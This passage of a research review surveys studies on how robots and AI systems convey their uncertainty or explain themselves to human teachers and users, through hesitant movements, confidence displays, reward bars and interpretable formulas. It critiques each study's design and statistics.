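cost = k × duration + 1/(final precision)

Precision is the inverse of the variance in the robot's belief, and k sets how much time matters. Suppose an unsure robot starts with a precision of 0.5, a confident one starts with 1, and a pause adds 0.5 to either. The pause reduces the unsure robot's variance from 2 to 1, but the confident robot's only from 1 to 0.67. Because the unsure robot's variance falls three times as much, an observer who sees a pause should suspect doubt. The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's average ratings, compared with about 0.3 when the researchers fitted it to random ratings. But they fitted three parameters to only eight timings and did not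 test the model on new ones.

The arm in these experiments was not actually uncertain, so people's ratings could not be checked for accuracy. The same is true of *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions*, in which 167 people only imagined that they had taught a robot and then watched it practise. The robot's gaze, arm speed and pauses changed how confident and how eager to learn it seemed.

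### Eleven features of an uncertain movement

*Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) treats hesitance as one point on a continuum of uncertainty that runs from confidence through curiosity, hesitance and fear to inactivity. It plots these states on two axes, each from −1 to 1. *Commitment* is how strongly the robot moves towards its goal or away from it, and *vigilance* is how much of its movement goes into checking its surroundings. Confidence combines full commitment with minimal vigilance (1, −1), curiosity is at (1, 1), hesitance is near (0, 0), fear is at (−1, 1), and inactivity is at (−1, −1). The axes draw on Laban Movement Analysis, a system for describing human movement by qualities such as strength, suddenness and restraint.

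Both axes can be measured from the gripper's velocity. The part that points straight at the target expresses commitment, and the part that carries the gripper sideways around the target expresses vigilance. For example, if the gripper is half a metre from the target and moves at 0.1 metres per second, at an angle of 60 degrees to the line between them, it closes the distance at 0.05 metres per second and circles the target at about 10 degrees per second.

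This gives four basic movements: approach, pause, retreat, and "probe" (an arc around the target at a constant distance). A fifth, "twitch", is a tilt or shiver that leaves the gripper in place. Eleven measurable features describe how the robot carries out these movements.

Bector and colleagues set the features by hand. They tried out movements on a real arm, asked three professional movement experts to judge them, adjusted the features and then made animations of the arm approaching an object. The confident version paused once. The hesitant version paused five times, backed away 5 centimetres three times, and accelerated half as hard towards the object. The curious version swung 20 degrees to the side between pauses. The fearful version paused four times, jerked back once and shivered.

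Fifty-five people completed an online survey. They watched the four videos together, described each in their own words, and then chose among confident, curious, hesitant, fearful, "none" and "other". The intended answer was the most common one every time:

| Intended state | Chose it | Most common confusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | 47 of 55 | None stood out |
| Curious | 29 of 55 | Hesitant (13) |
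| Hesitant | 34 of 55 | Fearful (14) |
| Fearful | 38 of 55 | None stood out |

People saw all four videos at once, so they could work out some answers by elimination. But if they had matched the four labels to the videos at random, only about 14 people would have labelled each video correctly. In their own words, people most often called the hesitant robot "confused".

Participants then watched pairs of videos that differed in one feature and said which expressed the intended state more strongly. The table shows the effect of increasing each feature. The numbers in brackets are how many people chose the higher value and how many chose the lower, and a dash means the researchers did not test that combination.

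| Feature increased | Confident | Curious | Hesitant | Fearful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approach acceleration | More (49–1) | No clear effect | Less (5–37) | Less (7–37) |
| Pause duration | Less (2–46) | No clear effect | More (36–5) | More (37–6) |
| Number of pauses | – | – | – | More (32–12) |
| Number of retreats | – | – | More (54–1) | More (45–3) |
| Retreat distance | – | – | More (42–8) | – |
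| Retreat acceleration | – | – | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Horizontal gaze (sideways swing around the target) | – | More (36–12) | – | – |
| Vertical gaze (up-and-down swing) | – | More (36–10) | – | – |
| Tilt angle | – | More (36–7) | No clear effect | – |
| Tilt speed | – | No clear effect | – | – |
| Shiver amplitude | – | – | – | No clear effect |

Thirteen of the 20 comparisons produced a clear preference. Retreats conveyed hesitance most strongly, and swings and tilts conveyed curiosity. The other seven comparisons had no clear winner, for different reasons. People split 24 to 22 on whether longer pauses made the robot look more curious. With the shiver, 30 people saw no difference between 8 and 12 degrees, which may be too small a step to notice in a video.

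These comparisons show that people can rank two movements side by side, but a teacher sees one movement at a time and has to judge it from memory. Each feature also had only two values, often far apart (pauses lasted 0.625 or 2.5 seconds), so the study doesn't show how many levels people could distinguish.

Longer pauses, more retreats and a slower approach strengthened both hesitance and fear. A designer who exaggerates them to show greater doubt may therefore make the robot look frightened instead. The survey could not detect this, because its questions covered only one state per pair. As in the timing study, the movements didn't reflect any real uncertainty. Bector and colleagues' framework does not yet calculate the features from what a robot perceives.

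The recordings in *Dance2Hesitate* could support a stricter test. Eleven dancers guided a robot arm towards a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy, producing 66 movements, each with a known intended level. Bangalore Raghu and colleagues published them without testing whether viewers can tell the levels apart.

### Comparing impressions with real confidence

To find out whether people judge the degree correctly, researchers need a robot with a confidence value of its own. Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, used a simple arm that picked up puzzle pieces with a magnet when someone asked for them in German. Its confidence in a piece was the probability of the best match minus that of the runner-up. The arm moved faster when it was more confident, and before it picked up the piece it waited for

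3 × (1 − confidence) seconds

If the program gave a green piece a probability of 0.6 and a similar piece 0.2, its confidence was 0.4, and the arm waited 1.8 seconds. In a second version, the arm always moved at full speed and waited 1.5 seconds, so it revealed doubt only when it changed course after a correction.

Students watched videos of both versions and rated the robot's confidence after it placed each piece. Across 11 students and eight clips per version, the ratings correlated with the robot's real confidence at 0.73 when its movement varied and at 0.40 when it did not. The difference was significant, so people could tell something about the degree of doubt from the movement.

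The evidence has limits, though. The test treated the 88 ratings for each version as independent, although each student gave eight of them. The clips also came from separate recordings, and a wider spread of confidence values in one set could have raised its correlation. Hough and Schlangen rescaled each person's ratings, so the result shows that people could judge which movements were more confident, but not that they could put a number on how confident any movement was.

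Schömbs and colleagues tested whether people could name the level. They made videos of a robot arm that checked pill boxes and showed its confidence in one of six ways. Sixty people, apparently ten per signal, sorted the clips into low confidence (16 to 23%), high confidence (91 to 98%) and 100%. The waiting time was 6 × (1 − confidence) seconds, and the travel time rose from 5 towards 10 seconds as confidence fell. The icon array was a grid of 100 small pill boxes, with the share that was lit up showing the confidence. Averaging the published figures within each level gives these shares of correct answers:

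| Signal | Low | High | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bar graph | 90% | 63% | 77% |
| Icon array | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| Gauge | 77% | 57% | 80% |
| Waiting time | 83% | 43% | 70% |
| Travel time | 53% | 50% | 53% |
| Waiting and travel time | 97% | 53% | 50% |

When waiting and travel time were combined, nearly everyone spotted low confidence, but people could hardly tell high confidence from certainty, unsurprisingly, since a robot with 94% confidence waits only 0.36 seconds. The combined movement therefore worked as a signal with two levels, "unsure" and "sure". The bar graph and the gauge were also hard to read near the top of the scale, and only two or three people in ten correctly classified a confidence of 98%. The icon array did better there, perhaps because people could see that a few boxes were dark.

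### Shipping the pills

Schömbs and colleagues then used the icon array and the combined movement in a laboratory experiment with 36 people. They told participants that a factory mishap had left some pills defective. For each package, the robot arm added a suspect box and signalled its confidence that the box was fine. The participant added a safe box and decided whether to ship the package or send it for more testing. Half of the participants saw the icon array on a phone attached to the arm, and the other half had only the arm's timing as a signal. Both groups worked beside a physical robot, so the experiment compares a screen with movement and doesn't test whether the robot's physical presence matters.

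Everyone handled ten packages at each level of confidence. In the low and high batches, two of the ten boxes came from the opposite range, which puts the true averages at roughly 35% and 80%. After each batch, people estimated the average:

| Batch | True average | Estimate with the screen | Estimate with movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | About 35% | 48% | 54% |
| High | About 80% | 73% | 80% |
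| 100% | 100% | 76% | 88% |

Both groups put the batches in the right order on average, but the results don't show that people read movement more accurately than the screen. The question asked for the robot's average "uncertainty", but the researchers treated the answers as confidence. Anyone who took the question literally would have answered 0% for the fully confident robot. A few such answers would explain the screen group's low average for that batch, where estimates varied widely (standard deviation 35 points).

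The signals influenced decisions. People shipped an average of 1.9 packages from the low batch, 7.2 from the high batch and 8.4 from the 100% batch. The movement group shipped 7.0 packages per batch and the screen group 4.7, a significant difference (p = 0.002).

Whether either group decided well depends on the standard. The researchers counted shipping as correct only when the robot was 100% confident. In the batch where it was, 12 of the 18 people in the movement group shipped all ten packages, compared with 7 of 18 in the screen group, though an exact test on these counts gives p = 0.18. But under this rule, people should have shipped an average of only 3.3 packages per batch across all three batches, and the movement group shipped more than twice as many.

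People's comments suggest why. Many in the screen group set a confidence threshold, such as 95%. The movement group tended to see the robot as either confident or not, so they probably thought a box was good enough to ship when the robot was 92% confident. This fits the earlier test, in which people could hardly tell high confidence from certainty by the arm's timing.

The screen caused a different problem. When it showed 100% every time, several people distrusted the robot and called it overconfident. In that batch, six of the 18 people in the screen group changed their mind about a package, while nobody in the movement group did. Schömbs and colleagues see this as a sign of more careful thought, but it could also mean that people doubted the display. That would be reasonable, since few real sensors give certain readings every time.

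Despite these differences, the two groups rated the robot similarly for trust and transparency. The study can't show whether displaying uncertainty improved anyone's decisions. The researchers drew the confidence values at random from each range, so no boxes were actually defective, and no group made decisions without a signal.

### Responding to a hesitant learner

Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, recorded how 23 people responded to hesitation in a robot that, unlike the one in the pill study, learned from them. The humanoid iCub had to learn a sequence of balls by trial and error while people gave it continuous feedback from −100 to +100 with a joystick. In one session, the robot only pointed at each ball it chose. In the other, it looked at the ball before pointing, and its face reacted to how the learning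 was going. When it was uncertain, it first moved its hand around in mid-air as if thinking.

When the robot only pointed, people began their feedback on average about halfway through the movement. When it looked first, they began during the look, before it pointed. Matarese and colleagues attribute the earlier feedback to the gaze.

People gave negative feedback during the mid-air movement. It was slightly negative if the robot went on to choose the right ball and more strongly negative if it went on to choose a wrong one. Matarese and colleagues suggest that people had noticed the robot needed help and wanted to tell it something. But a program that learns from rewards would treat negative feedback as punishment, so if the robot had counted it, hesitating before a correct choice would have made that choice less likely next time. It is unclear how people could tell right choices from wrong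 ones before the robot had looked at a ball.

People found the more expressive robot more likeable and lifelike. The study shows that they noticed the hesitation and reacted to it, but it used only one level of hesitation, so it could not test whether people could tell how uncertain the robot was. The published results also don't include how well the robot learned or whether the earlier feedback was more accurate.

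*The hesitation of a robot* (2010) did find faster learning. People used instructions and rewards to teach a robot dog to shake hands. One version waited a long time before acting at the start of training and less as it learned, while the other always waited for the same medium time. The robot with the varying delay learned significantly more efficiently, and people thought it was more teachable.

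The delay may have helped without anyone reading it as doubt. Long waits early on gave people more time to instruct the robot when it most needed instruction, which was one reason for using the delay. Sophie's gaze experiment had the same weakness, because the pauses grew longer with uncertainty. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing two robots that wait equally long, only one of which looks unsure while it waits.

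## Experiments that vary how much people are told

Like the robot-dog experiment, most comparisons of robot signals vary more than the amount of information, because the richer display usually also differs in kind, timing or position. Among the robot-teaching studies so far, the one closest to testing amount alone used a cartoon learner that showed its guess with or without its confidence. Cleaner tests exist, but most use software, and most of their participants were judging a system rather than teaching it.

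### Complete and truthful explanations

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes an explanation's *completeness*, which is how much of the system it covers, from its *soundness*, which is how truthful each part is. After the two examples in the lesson about "red", the statement "colour matters" is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out size and shape. "The rule is small red circles" covers all three features but is unsound, because the learner is still considering three other rules.

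The system in their study recommended music. It found 15 people who listened to the same artists as the user and picked other artists from their playlists. Then 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness, voted on whether the user would like a particular song. If 93 voted yes, the program reported a confidence of 93%. (The measure used for "red" would give (93 − 7)/100 = 0.86.)

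Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, with one of four sets of explanations on paper:

| Version | People | Why this song | Similar listeners shown | Confidence | Chart of the whole process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very sound, very complete | 4 | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium on both | 5 | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
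| Very sound, less complete | 4 | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Less sound, very complete | 4 | A rule with one feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

After each song, a researcher asked participants why the program had chosen it. Kulesza and colleagues subtracted the number of incorrect statements each person made from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

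Three of the four highest scores came from people given the fullest version of the explanations, and most people given the medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest version to overload people and the medium one to work best. People given the two most complete versions named more features that the program used (5.5 on average, against 4.3) and fewer that it did not (4.6 against 6.3). They were also more likely to think the explanations were worth the effort.

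Soundness may have affected trust. The three lowest ratings came from people who saw the one-feature rule, one of whom couldn't understand why the program kept going back to loudness. But the rule was also much shorter than the sample of trees, so the experiment can't separate the effect of soundness from that of detail.

The sample of trees also had a drawback. People who saw it expressed doubt or asked for more information about twice as often as the others. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that it drew attention away from the chart of the whole process. People with the trees viewed the chart 0.8 times on average, while people with the one-feature rule viewed it 1.4 times. However, half of the people with the trees never received the chart. If the average includes them, the other half viewed it 1.6 times on average, and the difference disappears.

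Only two people mentioned the program's confidence, once each. But the researcher had asked why the program chose a song, and "93% confident" doesn't answer that, so the result doesn't show that a teacher would ignore confidence.

With four or five people per version, the study can only suggest that more complete explanations help. All 17 people had a list of every feature the program could use, but all of them, even those given the fullest explanations, at some point thought the program had information it lacked, such as the singer's tone of voice.

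### Two explanations together

A person may be able to describe a system but not predict what it will do. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested both abilities in 124 people who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched a trained program play a simple strategy game with 14 decisions, each requiring it to attack one of four objects. They predicted each target before seeing the program's choice. One group saw nothing else, one also saw *reward bars*, one saw *saliency maps*, and one saw both.

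Reward bars split the value of an action into parts. Sophie's program stored a single value for each action, but this one added up six:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Each part predicted one type of reward, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or penalties for damaging a friendly one. Suppose one target is worth 60 points for damage to the enemy and −50 for damage to friends, and another is worth 20 and −5. The totals are 10 and 15, so the program attacks the second. Someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell that the program is avoiding harm to friends, but the bars for each type of reward show this.

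A saliency map highlights the objects that most influenced a bar. The researchers calculated it by changing one property of an object at a time, such as its size or health, and measuring how much the bar moved. With four targets and six types of reward, each decision could have 24 bars, each with five maps.

At the end, people described how the program made its decisions. Those who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both, but they do not report whether both were better than reward bars alone. When they pooled the groups, reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012) and saliency maps did not (p = 0.086). The scoring rubric also favoured reward bars somewhat, because one of its four main points was that the program tries to maximise its score.

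The best argument for the extra detail is that it exposed the kind of flaw a teacher would want to know about. The program had sometimes hit friendly forts at random during training, so it had learned to expect penalties for hitting them even when it attacked an enemy. Eight people noticed this, all of whom had seen the reward bars.

But the explanations did not consistently improve people's predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both kinds of explanation did worst and people with neither did best. One person without explanations correctly reasoned that the program would attack the enemy with the least health, while some of those with both tried to take everything into account. By itself, this ranking is weak evidence, since randomly ordering four groups would produce it at about one decision in 12. The timing data are more convincing. People with both kinds ran out of time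 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At every decision, the two explanations together also added more time than the sum of what each added alone.

At another decision, everyone who saw only the reward bars guessed wrong. The right answer depended on how much the program's own health affected its choice, which the maps could show. So people needed the maps' detail here, even though it slowed them down at some other decisions.

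### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) kept a system's output the same and changed only how much of its workings people could see. In four experiments, a program helped 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments. The program used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Half of the people saw its formula, including the weights, and half saw only the resulting price. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

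In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what price the program would predict. But they were no better at using the program, and on ordinary apartments they strayed from its predictions about as much as people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. Everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the program's price.

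The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, even if there was only one bedroom. To test whether people would notice the problem, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The program overpriced it, and people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result (p < 0.001). Judging by the test statistics, the effect was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, which is modest but well supported.

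Two further experiments investigated the reason. In one, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the program, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the other, with 800 people, some saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the price. With the warning, seeing the formula made no significant difference, and estimates improved both for people who saw it and for those who didn't.

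Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. The results fit this explanation, but the warning also asked people to take the unusual layout into account, so it would have helped people who had noticed the layout but trusted the formula anyway. In either case, a short message about where the program might fail helped more than a full account of how it worked.

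The eight-feature formula, which gave people the most information, produced the worst results in the first two experiments. People who saw it were worse at guessing the program's predictions than people who saw no formula. The researchers noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, but it appeared in both experiments. They recommend hiding the program's workings until a user asks for them.

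### A learner that explains its questions

*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) tested a program that, unlike those above, learned from its users. Thirty-six people taught it to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The program asked them about the cases it was least sure of and learned from each answer. A third saw only the case, a third also saw the program's prediction, and a third saw the case, the prediction and a bar chart of the five features that had influenced the prediction most.

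Everyone answered 20 questions from a program that had barely started and 20 from one that had nearly finished learning:

| What people saw | Gain in accuracy, early program | Gain in accuracy, late program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case | 13.7 points | 0.1 points |
| The case and the prediction | 11.7 points | 0.2 points |
| The case, the prediction and the reasons | 11.8 points | −0.2 points |

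The differences between the groups were not significant, though with 12 people in each, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

The reasons did help people judge the program's progress. On a five-point scale, people who saw them rated their trust in the early program at 2.42 and in the late one at 2.99. People who saw less showed no such rise. Being able to tell whether a learner is finished should help a teacher decide when to stop, but the experiment couldn't test this because everyone had to answer exactly 20 questions.

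People who had done well during practice labelled cases more accurately when they saw the program's reasons as well as its prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. Those who had done badly labelled cases less accurately when they saw the reasons, and more often agreed with the program when it was wrong. People who said they did not enjoy thinking hard were less satisfied when they saw the reasons.

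The program may not have gained from the explanations for two reasons. It chose all the cases itself, so people could not use what they learned about it to pick better ones. It also did not use their ratings of its reasons. People rated the reasons higher when the prediction was right than when it was wrong (p < 0.01), so the ratings contained information the program could have used.

### A few more words from a partner

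A few well-chosen words need not overwhelm people, though long explanations may. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used recordings of people telling the AI model GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place. The person knew the target pattern but could not see the pieces. The AI often just repeated a vague instruction, even when it had picked the wrong piece.

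The researchers asked 210 new people to take the instructor's role, read these exchanges and decide whether to accept each move. One group read the original message. Another read it with a precise description of the chosen piece added, which made it about five words longer on average. Two more groups also saw an expression of doubt on some moves. In one, the researchers attached it to about half of the wrong moves and to no correct ones. In the other, it appeared when the AI's stated uncertainty was high. A fifth group read the original message but could see the board.

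Only 36% of the moves were correct. The last column of the table uses this figure to work out how often people would accept a correct move or decline a wrong one:

| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| Description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description and well-aimed doubt | 74% | 36% | 67% |
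| Description and the AI's own doubt | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| The board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

A description alone prevented many mistakes, because the person could compare it with the piece they had in mind. When doubt was shown in the right places, people did almost as well as those who could see the board. But a real system could not place doubt this accurately, because the researchers used the right answers to decide where to show it.

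The AI's own uncertainty flags were much less useful. Flagged moves were wrong 69% of the time, hardly more than the 64% for all moves. People still responded strongly to the flags, and acceptance of correct moves fell from 87% to 49% when the AI flagged them. The AI was particularly poor at recognising uncertainty caused by similar pieces. In a separate test, adding lookalikes raised its error rate but barely changed its stated uncertainty, because it often became confident in the wrong piece.

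Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, varied the length of a physical robot's explanations. Fifty-five people helped a Baxter robot put objects on a shelf. When it failed, the robot gave a short, medium or long explanation. In the short one, it said what it could not do and asked for help. In the medium one, it added the cause, for example that the object did not fit in its gripper, and in the long one it also mentioned the last step that had worked. Three groups each heard one length in all four rounds. For two other groups, the robot started with long explanations and shortened them, either gradually or abruptly.

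People's success in fixing a failure depended on both the type of failure and the amount of explanation. Their satisfaction in each round also depended on what the robot had told them before. This makes sense, because someone who already knows that heavy boxes are a problem doesn't need to hear why again. The comparison probably understates how much the verbal explanations helped, since the robot also shook its head and gestured in every condition. The researchers added these movements after people struggled with the short explanations in pilot tests. Khanna and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Das and colleagues, which found that people identified failures and solutions best when the explanation included both the cause and the previous steps.

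### What people want to know about present robots

A *robot foundation model* is a general-purpose model, trained on many tasks, that lets a robot attempt a new task from an instruction. Users may therefore ask for a task it has never been tested on. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how people interpret the information available in such cases.

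They recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Each person judged 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door. The researchers combined four kinds of information in all 16 possible ways, from none to all four, so this is one of the few robot studies that varied amount systematically:

| Information | Example | Found it useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
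| Estimated success rate | The robot expects to succeed one time in five | 79% |
| Estimated failure | It may pick up the wrong object | 63% |
| Success rate on a similar task | It succeeded four times out of five | 84% |
| Failure on a similar task | It grasped the can, then stopped | 71% |

After judging the robot, people watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the outcome at random according to the robot's real success rate on that task.

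Each kind of information made people feel better informed, both before and after the video. Higher success rates made them more comfortable with the robot. But the amount of information accounted for only about 1% of the variation in comfort and trust. The estimated success rate was the only information that significantly improved people's predictions of the outcome.

With that estimate, people's predictions were right 61.9% of the time. The average success rate was about 66%, so someone who predicted success every time would have done slightly better. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, which counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. The researchers had taken the estimates from real tests of the same task and presented them as the robot's own, so a real robot's estimates would be less accurate.

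How informed people feel is a poor guide to how much they know, so other recent studies that measure people's impressions also call for caution. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people preferred explanations that balanced detail with clarity over two alternatives, but this preference was based on ratings of trust and satisfaction. *SPIRIT* (2026) describes a robot that signals its uncertainty through mixed reality and touch, and reports a questionnaire that asked 15 people how aware they felt of the robot's actions.

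In their comments, 31 people in the foundation-model study preferred real data and 30 preferred estimates. Some combined the two. Five described a threshold, for example that a success rate below 70% felt "iffy". Nineteen said that results from another task were useful only if the task was similar enough.

When Sheidlower and colleagues asked what else would help, 38 people wanted more of the same kinds of information. Others asked about the robot's strength and sensing, its speed, how it handles a changed environment, how serious its failures are and whether it can recover from them. Eight wanted to watch it try the task repeatedly. Fourteen people who saw a real robot put soup cans on a shelf gave similar answers, and also thought about the space the robot would take up and the damage a dropped can might do to a tiled floor.

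### Relying on a system and teaching it

A success rate helps a user decide whether to let the robot try, but does little to help a teacher decide what to show it next. In the lesson about "red", "I am right about 19 of the 24 objects" could be enough for someone who wants to use the learner, especially if they have only blue and green objects to sort. Information about failures did not significantly improve people's predictions in the foundation-model study, but a teacher can use a report such as "it grasped the can, then stopped" to decide where to begin.

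Teachers also usually know the right answer. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and others in which a program's confidence scores influenced when people accepted its advice but did not improve their decisions, because people found the same cases difficult as the program did. This is less of a problem in a lesson, where the teacher can resolve the robot's doubt. It may still have been a problem in the study of income predictions, where people's own answers were right only about 54 to 67% of the time.

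In the apartment experiments, participants had to judge whatever apartment came next, and the formula distracted them from odd layouts. But the researchers had used the same formula's large weight on bathrooms to work out which apartments the program would overprice. A teacher who chooses examples is in the researchers' position, so details that hinder someone checking one prediction at a time might help the teacher find the next example.

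They would help only if the teacher had the time and skill to use them. The extra time that people needed for two explanations in the strategy game would also be a drawback in a lesson, and a teacher who has to watch a moving robot may have less time to spare. Changing how the information arrives may reduce the time needed. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* describes an experiment that varied both the depth of an explanation and whether people received it all at once or in stages. Its most important finding was that the effect of depth depended on how the explanation was delivered.

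*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still lists as an open question which displays of uncertainty non-experts can understand and act on. A direct test for teaching would let people choose their own examples while the learner described its uncertainty in more or less detail, always at the same level of abstraction. The learner could name one feature it was unsure about, name all of them, or name all of them with a number for each. Researchers could then compare the examples people chose and what the learner knew at the end.
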